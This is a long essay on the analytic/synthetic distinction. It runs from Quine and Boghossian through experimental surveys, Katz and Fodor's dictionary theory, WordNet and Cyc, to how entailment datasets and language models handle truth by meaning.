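In 1973 Quine proposed a milder criterion, on which a sentence is analytic if "everybody learns that it is true by learning its ..." (quoted in Margolis and Laurence 2003, *Should We Trust Our Intuitions?*). This excludes the sentence about black dogs, since nobody has to learn of a black dog in order to learn "black" and "dog". It also makes analyticity a question about how children learn words, which psychologists could investigate. Margolis and Laurence object that people easily give up what they learned along with a word. Many of us first heard of Columbus as the man who discovered America, yet we have no trouble supposing that a Viking got there first.

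The word "everybody" causes another problem. Tommy learned "bachelor" from a definition but his sister didn't, so "No bachelor is married" may fail the criterion. Quine's 1991 version applies to one speaker at a time, so the sentence can be analytic for Tommy but not for his sister.

### Understanding without agreement

In *Analyticity Reconsidered*, Boghossian (1996) separates two ideas that philosophers had called "truth by meaning". A sentence is metaphysically analytic if its meaning alone makes it true. It is epistemically analytic if anyone who grasps its meaning is thereby justified in believing it. He gives up the metaphysical notion and defends the epistemic one. According to Margolis and Laurence (2001), in *Boghossian on Analyticity*, his main claims are that Quine's criticisms don't affect epistemic analyticity, that it can explain how we know logic a priori, and that we can reject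 it only by denying that there are facts about meaning.

If understanding and justification go together in this way, we might look for analytic sentences by finding those that every competent speaker accepts. Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that there are none. His example is

(28) Every vixen is a vixen.

Peter believes that "Every F is a G" implies that there are Fs. He also believes a conspiracy theory that there are no foxes, so he thinks (28) is false. On Stephen's theory of vague words, "This is a vixen" is neither true nor false of some borderline creatures, such as certain remote ancestors of foxes. He also holds that an "if" sentence is neither true nor false when both its halves are neither. So he thinks "If this is a vixen, it is a vixen" isn't true of those creatures, and he concludes that (28) isn't true either. Both men have strange views, but they speak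 English fluently and can explain why they reject (28).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* describes a more everyday case of Williamson's. When asked whether Bill is bald, someone may answer "He is and he isn't" but refuse to say simply that he is. If we take her at her word, she doesn't follow the rule for inferring A from "A and B", although she surely understands "and".

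Boghossian's defense depends on what it takes to have a concept. In a later paper, he distinguishes two ways meaning could justify a belief. A person might reason from a premise about what a word means. Or being prepared to reason with a concept in certain ways might be part of having it, and then no premise about meaning is necessary. On the second account, a defender can say that Peter and Stephen have different concepts from ours, so they aren't rejecting what we mean by (28).

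This is reasonable to say about Peter. He accepts "If there are any vixens, every vixen is a vixen", so he and his opponents may differ only over what "every" means. It is less convincing about Stephen, who thinks his theory describes the word "if" that everyone uses. Williamson would say that Stephen does use our word but is wrong about it, as someone may use "cat" correctly and have a false theory of cats.

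Williamson concludes more broadly that, to a first approximation, understanding makes nothing available to philosophy. *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* questions this step because his argument must extend beyond agreement to threaten every view that connects understanding with knowledge. For example, understanding might give Stephen a good reason to accept (28), even if he ignores that reason because of his theory. In that case, universal agreement is not a mark of epistemic analyticity, and a survey can't detect such analyticity directly.

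Boghossian later came to think that understanding can't explain everything we seem to know a priori. For example, we know that nothing is red and green all over. But neither color concept includes the other, and having both seems to require nothing more than having each one.

### Questionnaires

The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess began to study such questions empirically in the 1930s. *Experimental Philosophy* reports that discussions with the logician Alfred Tarski and others he met in Vienna partly inspired him, and that his work met resistance, largely from philosophers who wanted to keep psychology out of logic. Naess gave people pairs of sentences and asked whether both made the same assertion, or whether they could imagine circumstances in which they would accept one and reject the other. After finishing his own paper, Carnap read Naess's 1953 book and thought it gave abundant evidence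 that claims about meaning can be tested.

In 1957 Leo Apostel, Wolfe Mays, Albert Morf and Jean Piaget published experiments on analyticity. They asked people to sort sentences, sometimes under headings the experimenters supplied and sometimes without any. Quine took the results to suggest that the intuition of analyticity comes in degrees. That would fit his view and White's, but people can give graded responses about a category with a sharp boundary. In 1983 the psychologists Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman reported that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, although being odd is not a matter of degree.

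Speakers can give inconsistent answers even about the stock examples. Margolis and Laurence list "Chairs are furniture" among the sentences that seem clearly analytic. The psychologist James Hampton found in 1982 that people agree that chairs are furniture and that car seats are chairs, but deny that car seats are furniture. If "Chairs are furniture" had no exceptions, these answers would contradict each other.

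Recent experimental philosophers have mostly used Carnap's method without his terminology, describing a case and asking whether a word applies. In 2003 Joshua Knobe told 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a plan to raise profits. Some heard that the plan would also harm the environment and others that it would help it, and in both stories the chairman doesn't care about this effect. Of those who heard about the harm, 82 percent said he harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23 percent of the others said he helped it intentionally. The answers may show that "intentionally" has a moral component in its meaning, or that people who want to blame someone misapply the word, and the percentages are consistent with both explanations.

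In 2001, Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich asked students about Bob, who believes that his friend drives an American car. The car he has in mind was stolen, but his belief is still true because she replaced it with another American car. Of 66 Western students, 49 said that Bob only believes this, while 13 of 23 East Asian students said that he knows it. Later studies in several countries did not find this difference between cultures.

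### Does one sentence follow from another?

Researchers who train programs to process language have collected far more judgments of a related kind. They show people two sentences and ask whether someone who accepts the first should accept the second, reject it, or do neither. For years they treated the majority answer as correct and the others as mistakes.

In 2019 Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski tested this assumption by collecting about 50 ratings, on a sliding scale, for each of roughly 500 sentence pairs. If the disagreements had been careless errors, more ratings should have converged on a single answer. For many pairs, people still disagreed, even when given more context. The next year, Yixin Nie, Xiang Zhou and Mohit Bansal gathered 100 judgments for each of more than 3,000 pairs and again found disagreement on many of them. In 2024 Leon Weber-Genzel and colleagues had four annotators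 label 500 pairs, explain every label, and then judge whether their own and each other's explanations made sense. This lets researchers separate labels that annotators withdraw on reflection from labels they can defend.

These studies don't measure analyticity, because the question encourages people to use what they know about the world. To judge whether "Jack is rich" follows from "Jack is a pediatrician", a person has to decide how likely the conclusion must be. Lasting disagreement could come from different beliefs about doctors' pay, different standards of likelihood, or different meanings for "rich". Such disagreement doesn't refute Carnap, since he defined "analytic" for one speaker at a time, and two annotators may have slightly different languages. But it does count against assuming that English has one set of meaning rules that we could discover by asking almost any speaker.

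### What agreement would show

Even if people sorted new sentences into analytic and synthetic as consistently as Grice and Strawson expected, Quine could say that they were responding to how obvious the sentences are. He held that we can say "Everything is self-identical" is true because of how we use a word or because of an obvious trait of everything, and he saw no real difference between the two. This simple version of the reply fails because, as Margolis and Laurence note, it is obvious that the sky is blue, but nobody thinks that this is true by meaning.

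They offer a better version, in which people have a rough, unstated theory of meaning that picks out some of their habits of classifying things as due to what words mean. This would explain why people agree about bachelors and vixens, but the explanation works just as well if the theory is false. People might instead sort sentences by their similarity to the few examples philosophers gave them, and that similarity might have nothing to do with meaning. So agreement alone isn't evidence that there are analytic sentences.

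Their argument is sound, but it doesn't rule out another kind of evidence. If the unstated theory picks out real patterns in how people use words, then the intuitions respond to those patterns, and we can ask whether the patterns deserve the name "meaning". Paul Horwich, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, thinks a word's meaning depends on whichever use explains all its other uses. For example, people call blood and stop signs "red" because they use the word for a certain color they see in good light, and not the other way around.

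We could look for such an order in Karl's use of "raven". Suppose he refuses to call the white bird a raven. We could teach him about albinism, which can make a bird of a dark species white. If he now calls the bird a raven, his refusal probably came from a belief about birds. If he accepts everything we tell him and still refuses, "black" is more plausibly part of what he means. Quine would object that the lesson may have changed what Karl means by "raven", so we would need to show that the rest of Karl's use of the word stayed the same. The test also works better for "raven" than for theoretical terms like "space" or "number", because scientists may use such terms in many connected ways without any one use explaining the others.

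The encyclopedia also describes a lawsuit in Ontario in which the court had to decide whether the law could limit marriage to heterosexual couples. The parties thought this depended partly on what "marriage" means, and each side submitted sworn statements from philosophers. One philosopher said that the meaning of the word restricts it to a man and a woman, and another said that it doesn't. A survey of competent speakers could have shown the court how many people would call a union of two women a marriage, but not whether those who wouldn't were following a rule of meaning or expressing a belief about marriage.

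## Can the meaning rules of a whole language be collected?

The court in Ontario needed the meaning rules for one word, but a program that sorted any English sentence into analytic or synthetic would need them written down for the whole vocabulary. Linguists and computer scientists have been trying to write these rules since the early 1960s.

### Katz and Fodor's dictionary

In *The Structure of a Semantic Theory* (1963), Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor described what a complete account of the meanings in a language would contain. They wanted to add a theory of meaning to Noam Chomsky's new theory of grammar. Their theory has a dictionary and a set of projection rules, which combine the entries for single words into readings of whole sentences. Both are formal, so a machine could work out the readings without a speaker's intuitions about the language.

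An entry breaks each sense of a word into parts. Semantic markers, such as Human and Male, recur across the vocabulary and connect words with each other. Whatever is peculiar to one sense goes into a distinguisher. "Bachelor" has four senses:

| Sense | Markers | Distinguisher |
|---|---|---|
| single man | Human, Male | has never married |
| knight | Human, Male, Young | serves under another knight's standard |
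| graduate | Human | has the lowest academic degree |
| seal | Animal, Male, Young | fur seal without a mate in the breeding season |

Katz gave the test for analyticity in a separate paper. A sentence of the form "A is B" is analytic on a given reading if everything in the reading of B already occurs in the reading of A. Consider:

(29) The old bachelor is male.

1. "Old" conflicts with the marker Young, so the knight and the seal drop out.
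2. Two readings remain, the single man and the graduate.
3. The reading of "male" consists of the marker Male.
4. The single man's entry contains Male, so (29) is analytic on that reading.
5. The graduate's entry doesn't, so (29) is synthetic on that reading, and an old woman with a degree would make it false.

The check always ends because the entries are finite, like the lists of marks in a literal reading of Kant. Unlike those lists, the theory can handle an ambiguous word. But it has trouble with the most familiar example, "Bachelors are unmarried". The fact that a bachelor has never married is in the distinguisher, and Katz and Fodor don't let distinguishers connect one word with another. The check can succeed only if someone first turns that information into a marker.

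The philosopher David Lewis objected that the theory only translates English into another language, which he called "Markerese", and that a translation doesn't tell us when a sentence is true. A critic in *Semantics of Natural Language* concluded that Katz can't show that his analytic sentences are true. According to Begley's *Atomism and semantics in the philosophy of Jerrold Katz*, Katz answered that a reading is a hypothesis about the structure of a meaning, as a chemical formula is a hypothesis about the structure of a molecule. That answers the charge of mere translation, but answering the critic also requires a link between markers and things. We could supply one by adding that a word applies to exactly the things that meet every condition in its entry. Then (29) is true if it passes the check and the entry for "bachelor" is right.

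Katz and Fodor thought a machine could apply the dictionary but not write it. Every mechanical procedure linguists had proposed for building a dictionary from speakers' behavior had failed, and Katz and Fodor believed none could succeed. Instead, they proposed that a linguist compare two entries by holding the rest of the theory fixed and checking which entry gives the readings that fluent speakers give. A wrong reading may come from an entry or from a projection rule, so the linguist faces the same kind of choice as the student with the thermometer.

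### Where knowledge of words ends

Katz and Fodor also limited what their theory had to explain. A shop that advertises alligator shoes sells shoes made from alligators, while one that advertises horse shoes sells shoes for horses. We understand the signs because we know that horses wear shoes and alligators don't. Katz and Fodor argued that almost any fact can settle how to read some sentence. They convinced themselves with a party game in which one player named an obscure fact and the others invented a sentence that it disambiguated. Since nobody can write down everything that speakers know, Katz and Fodor left such facts out of the theory of meaning.

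Their own method makes this boundary hard to keep. In their first version of the entry, the knight's youth was part of the distinguisher. They moved it into a marker because speakers don't hear "The old bachelor finally died" as ambiguous between the knight and the single man. But speakers also know at once which bachelor is meant in

(30) The bachelor dried his flippers.

By the same reasoning, we should add a marker for having flippers, and then one for every other fact about seals that could settle which reading is meant. Bolinger (1965) criticized the division between markers and distinguishers in *The atomization of meaning*. Katz and Fodor can answer that each new marker complicates the theory, so it must be useful enough to justify the complication, and that the marker Young is useful in far more entries than a marker for flippers. This is a good reason to prefer some markers to others,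 but usefulness comes in degrees, as White had suspected the analytic/synthetic distinction does.

Katz later relied more openly on intuition. In *Common Sense in Semantics* (1982), he calls it the final arbiter of facts about meaning. "Naked nude", for example, is redundant and "naked nudist" isn't, so being naked is part of the meaning of "nude" but not of "nudist". We could test "unmarried bachelor" in the same way. The test is less helpful with "black raven", which a person may hear as redundant only because she is certain that all ravens are black.

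Chomsky's grammar suggests a stricter test, which is whether a bad sentence stays bad inside a longer one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analyticity and Chomskyan Linguistics* applies this test to violations of grammar and of supposed meaning rules. "Who did John and kiss Mary?" is bad English, and so is "Sue wondered who did John and kiss Mary". "Some bachelor is married" also sounds wrong, but "Sue denied that some bachelor is married" is fine. This suggests that our knowledge of grammar doesn't exclude "Some bachelor is married", and that the sentence sounds wrong for some other reason, perhaps because of what we believe.

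A few facts about meaning do affect grammar. "Sue doesn't like pistachios at all" is good English and "Sue likes pistachios at all" isn't, because "at all" needs a negative or similar context. *An Overview of Lexical Semantics* (2008) discusses how linguists use such evidence to find structure in word meanings. Charles Fillmore described a well-known case in 1970. We can turn "Ann broke the window" into "The window broke", but not "Ann hit the window" into "The window hit". Verbs that describe a change in the thing acted on often behave like "break", and verbs that describe only contact behave like "hit", so the meaning of "break" plausibly includes a change. But this kind of evidence gives only broad categories, and no rule of English grammar depends on whether pediatricians are doctors.

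### Against definitions

Fodor came to reject the view that words break into parts. In *Against definitions*, Fodor, Garrett and colleagues (1980) argued that theories of reference, inference and understanding all do better without definitions, and reported experiments on how people understand sentences. The main test concerned the verb "kill". If "kill" means "cause to die", then "John killed Mary" contains a hidden clause in which Mary is the subject of "die", so John and Mary should be less directly related than they are in "John hit Mary". People rated how closely related two words in a sentence seemed. This method had detected the difference between "John ate an apple" and "John wanted an apple", where there may be no particular apple that John wants. The ratings showed no such difference for "kill".

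*In defense of definitions* (Pitt 1999) points out a weakness in this design. Fodor and his colleagues checked their method on sentences whose differences, by their own account, don't come from definitions. The method might detect those differences but miss the ones that definitions make, so we can learn little from a negative result. A defender of definitions can also say that people know the parts of a word's definition without going through them every time they hear the word, much as we can use a telephone number without thinking about each digit.

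The group also argued from inferences like the one from "The sky is blue" to "The sky is colored", which cause the same trouble for definitions as (4), the sentence about red things. Fodor and his colleagues proposed to handle all such inferences with meaning postulates and to treat every word as simple. Pitt replies that a word can have parts without having a definition. "Blue" may contain the idea of color even though we could complete a definition only by adding blueness itself.

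He also thinks that postulates leave too much unexplained. "Father" means the same as "male parent", "male father" is redundant, and "Bob is a father" implies "Bob is male". These three facts have one explanation if "father" has the parts "male" and "parent", but we need to list them separately if it has no parts. Postulates also don't distinguish "Bob is blue, so he is colored" from "Bob has two parents, so he has fewer than six", though the second inference depends on arithmetic.

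Pitt is right that parts explain more than a list does, but his argument applies best to words like "father", which belong to a small system of kinship terms. In *Is Semantics Possible?*, Putnam (1970) observed that "bachelor" has an explicit definition but the overwhelming majority of general names don't. Anyone covering a whole language has to say what to enter for "tiger" and "lemon".

### WordNet, SNOMED CT and Cyc

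WordNet, which the psychologist George Miller and his colleagues at Princeton began in the mid-1980s, avoids the problem by not requiring definitions. It groups English words into about 117,000 sets of synonyms and links these sets. To check whether all pediatricians are doctors, a program follows the "kind of" links upward from "pediatrician" to "medical specialist" and then to "doctor". The search is short and works for a very large part of the vocabulary.

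WordNet also links "whale" up to "mammal", and nothing marks this link as a discovery of zoology and the other as a matter of word meaning. The links are also much less informative than the entries of an ordinary dictionary. A program can learn from them that a bachelor is a man, but the fact that he has never been married appears in a gloss, a short English explanation that the program would have to interpret. *What Knowledge is Needed to Solve the RTE5 Textual Entailment Challenge?* (2018) examines what a program could do if someone had turned all the glosses into correct logical axioms, which nobody had done.

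SNOMED CT's developers can define many diseases, such as appendicitis, by location or cause, but they don't give sufficient conditions for most kinds of organism, as Putnam's remark would lead us to expect. So a program can't infer a bacterium's species from a description. Even in medicine, then, the definitions rely on many undefined terms, whose meaning depends on how doctors and biologists use them.

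Lenat's Cyc project went much further toward writing everything down. In 1986 he estimated that the project would need at least 250,000 rules. According to Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project, Cyc had grown to about 30 million assertions and had taken some 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars. Lenat died in 2023. The company he founded still owns the knowledge base, and in 2017 it withdrew the free version that outside researchers had used.

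Cyc decides whether a sentence is true by searching for arguments for and against it among the assertions that hold in a given context. It can therefore use facts that Katz and Fodor left out, such as the fact that horses wear shoes. But since its developers never separated rules of meaning from other assertions, Cyc can justify an answer but can't determine whether the answer depends on meaning alone. A finished Cyc would be a catalogue of what people know, and someone would still have to pick out the meaning rules from it.

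### Inferences from meaning and from everything else

The question of whether to separate the two kinds of knowledge came up again when researchers began to test programs on ordinary text. In 2005 Ido Dagan and his colleagues organized the first Recognizing Textual Entailment competition. For each problem, the program was given a text and a separate sentence, and had to decide whether a typical reader of the text would infer that the sentence was most likely true.

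Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch objected the same year that this mixed different kinds of inference. They distinguished three that depend on language: what a sentence entails, what it presupposes, and what a speaker suggests by using it. They put conclusions that need general knowledge of the world in a less clearly defined fourth class, and wanted the test problems to reflect these differences. Verbs with an infinitive illustrate how much a program can do with language alone. Suppose a text reads

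(31) Ann didn't forget to make Jack leave.

1. If someone forgets to do a thing, they don't do it, and if they don't forget to do it, they do it.
2. So Ann made Jack leave.
3. If someone makes a person do a thing, the person does it.
4. So Jack left.

A program can do this if it knows how each verb behaves with and without "not". It needs no information about Ann or Jack. If we remove "didn't", we conclude from step 1 that Ann did not make Jack leave. He may have left anyway, so we can't infer whether he did.

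Christopher Manning, a computer scientist at Stanford, replied in 2006 that people draw no such line when they read, and that useful programs shouldn't either. *Robust Textual Inference* (Manning 2006), the abstract of a talk that year, describes the task as drawing the conclusions a human would draw from a text, using whatever common sense is needed. Someone searching for evidence that cell phones affect male fertility wants to find an article reporting that mobile phones can lower sperm counts, and doesn't care which steps between the two depend on the meaning of "fertility" and which on biology. Zaenen and her colleagues answered that they had never asked anyone to exclude world knowledge, only to mark where an inference used it.

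The two sides had different purposes, and each was right for its own purpose. Manning's test is better for evaluating a search engine. But we can't use a program's score on it to judge how well the program handles truth by meaning, because the test doesn't label which of its problems depend on meaning.

Recording this would also have been harder than (31) makes it look, because two careful annotators could disagree about how to classify an inference. For example, one problem in a later competition requires a program to infer that a river overflowed its banks from the statement that it flooded. Most people would say that this is just what "flood" means when we speak of rivers. But a river can also flood fields through the ground when the water table rises, without going over its banks, and in that case we might still say that the river had flooded.

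### Models without stated rules

Programs that learn from examples don't need anyone to write the rules. In 2015 Samuel Bowman and his colleagues released about 570,000 pairs of English sentences that people had labeled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. A program trained on such pairs learns to predict the labels people gave. In 2018 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues found that a simple program could predict about 67 percent of the labels from the second sentence alone, without comparing it to the first. Guessing would get about a third right. The people who wrote the sentences left clues, such as using "not" more often in contradictions.

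Large language models learn from far more text, mainly by predicting the next word. In 2023 Nick McKenna and colleagues tested several families of these models on whether one sentence follows from another. The models tended to accept a conclusion if it had appeared in their training text, whatever the premise was. A person makes the same kind of mistake if she concludes from "Everyone in Paris is in France" that Paris is the capital of France because she already knows that it is. Frege's distinction between how we come to believe something and what justifies it applies to such errors.

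In a 2025 study, Juan Diego Rodriguez, Aaron Mueller and Kanishka Misra told language models that a category had a made-up property and asked whether a second, narrower category had it too. If all birds have a property, then sparrows and penguins both have it, because both are birds. A program that followed WordNet's links would accept the two conclusions equally. The models were more likely to say that the second category had the property when it belonged to the first and also closely resembled it. They had learned something about which categories include which, but their answers also depended on similarity, which doesn't affect whether the conclusion follows.

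Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind. A model that writes out its reasoning can explicitly apply the rule "All birds have it, and penguins are birds", which improves its answers about what follows from given sentences. Using a model to build an ontology, however, requires it to supply the rules itself. In 2023 Hamed Babaei Giglou, Jennifer D'Souza and Sören Auer tested models on assigning terms to types and finding which types include which, using WordNet and vocabularies from geography and medicine. They concluded that the models of that time weren't good enough to build ontologies by themselves, but might be useful assistants after further training.

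Neuhaus and Hastings raise an objection that a better score wouldn't answer. They hold that ontology developers have to create agreement, and their 2024 summary, *The illusory goal of automating ontology development*, applies this view to language models. Experts who use a word differently often leave the difference implicit in their writings. A model trained on those writings can't learn a consensus that the experts haven't reached. It learns to continue texts of either kind, so it may answer yes to "Is an X a kind of Y?" on one occasion and no on another.

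The point about inconsistent answers could become outdated if developers make a model that always gives the same answer. The rest of the argument would still hold, because a consistent answer is only one more opinion until the people concerned accept it. Neuhaus and Hastings conclude that nobody can fully automate a process that by definition requires participation. A model could still collect conflicting definitions of "cell", show biologists where they differ and draft a compromise. The biologists could even vote in advance to adopt the draft, in which case their vote would make its definitions the agreed ones.

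In *When the Pure Reasoner Meets the Impossible Object*, Amouhadi (2026) further trained two copies of a language model with eight billion parameters. The first learned from 950 tautologies and WordNet definitions, such as "Every dog is a canine". The second learned from 110 statements that an invented object, Artifact Alpha, is both a square and a circle. Amouhadi then asked about the object 500 times in each condition. The original model proposed a shape that reconciles the two descriptions, such as a cylinder, in 9.0 percent of its answers, and called the object simply a square or simply a circle in 3.6 percent. For the second copy, these figures were 1.0 and 30.8 percent.

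The paper calls its two kinds of training analytic and synthetic, but the experiment tests what happens when a small model memorizes a contradiction. It doesn't compare meaning rules with facts, because the second set contained a contradiction about one object rather than ordinary facts like the incomes of pediatricians. The two versions also differed in the amount and intensity of training, and the main table of results leaves out the version trained on definitions. A simple classifier could identify which version had produced a given internal state, but it was used on only 21 states, and any two rounds of training might produce such detectable differences.

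If we ask a current language model whether all pediatricians are doctors, it will answer yes and probably add that this is true by definition. It learned both the sentence and the explanation from what people have written, so its answer is best understood as a prediction of what speakers accept and the reasons they would give. Such predictions can be useful evidence. A linguist can spend an afternoon asking a model Carnap's questions about white ravens and horned horses in many languages, and where speakers agree, the model's answers will usually match theirs.

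But the model is like a robot that keeps definitions and facts in a single store, because the same training shaped its answers about meaning and about money. So its answers don't show which sentences are rules of meaning. Its explanations don't settle this either, since they are predictions of the same sort.

A model can come closer to computing truth by meaning if a person first states the rules. It can then write a formal proof that all pediatricians are doctors, which Lean can check. The result depends on that person's definition, not on how often people have written the sentence.
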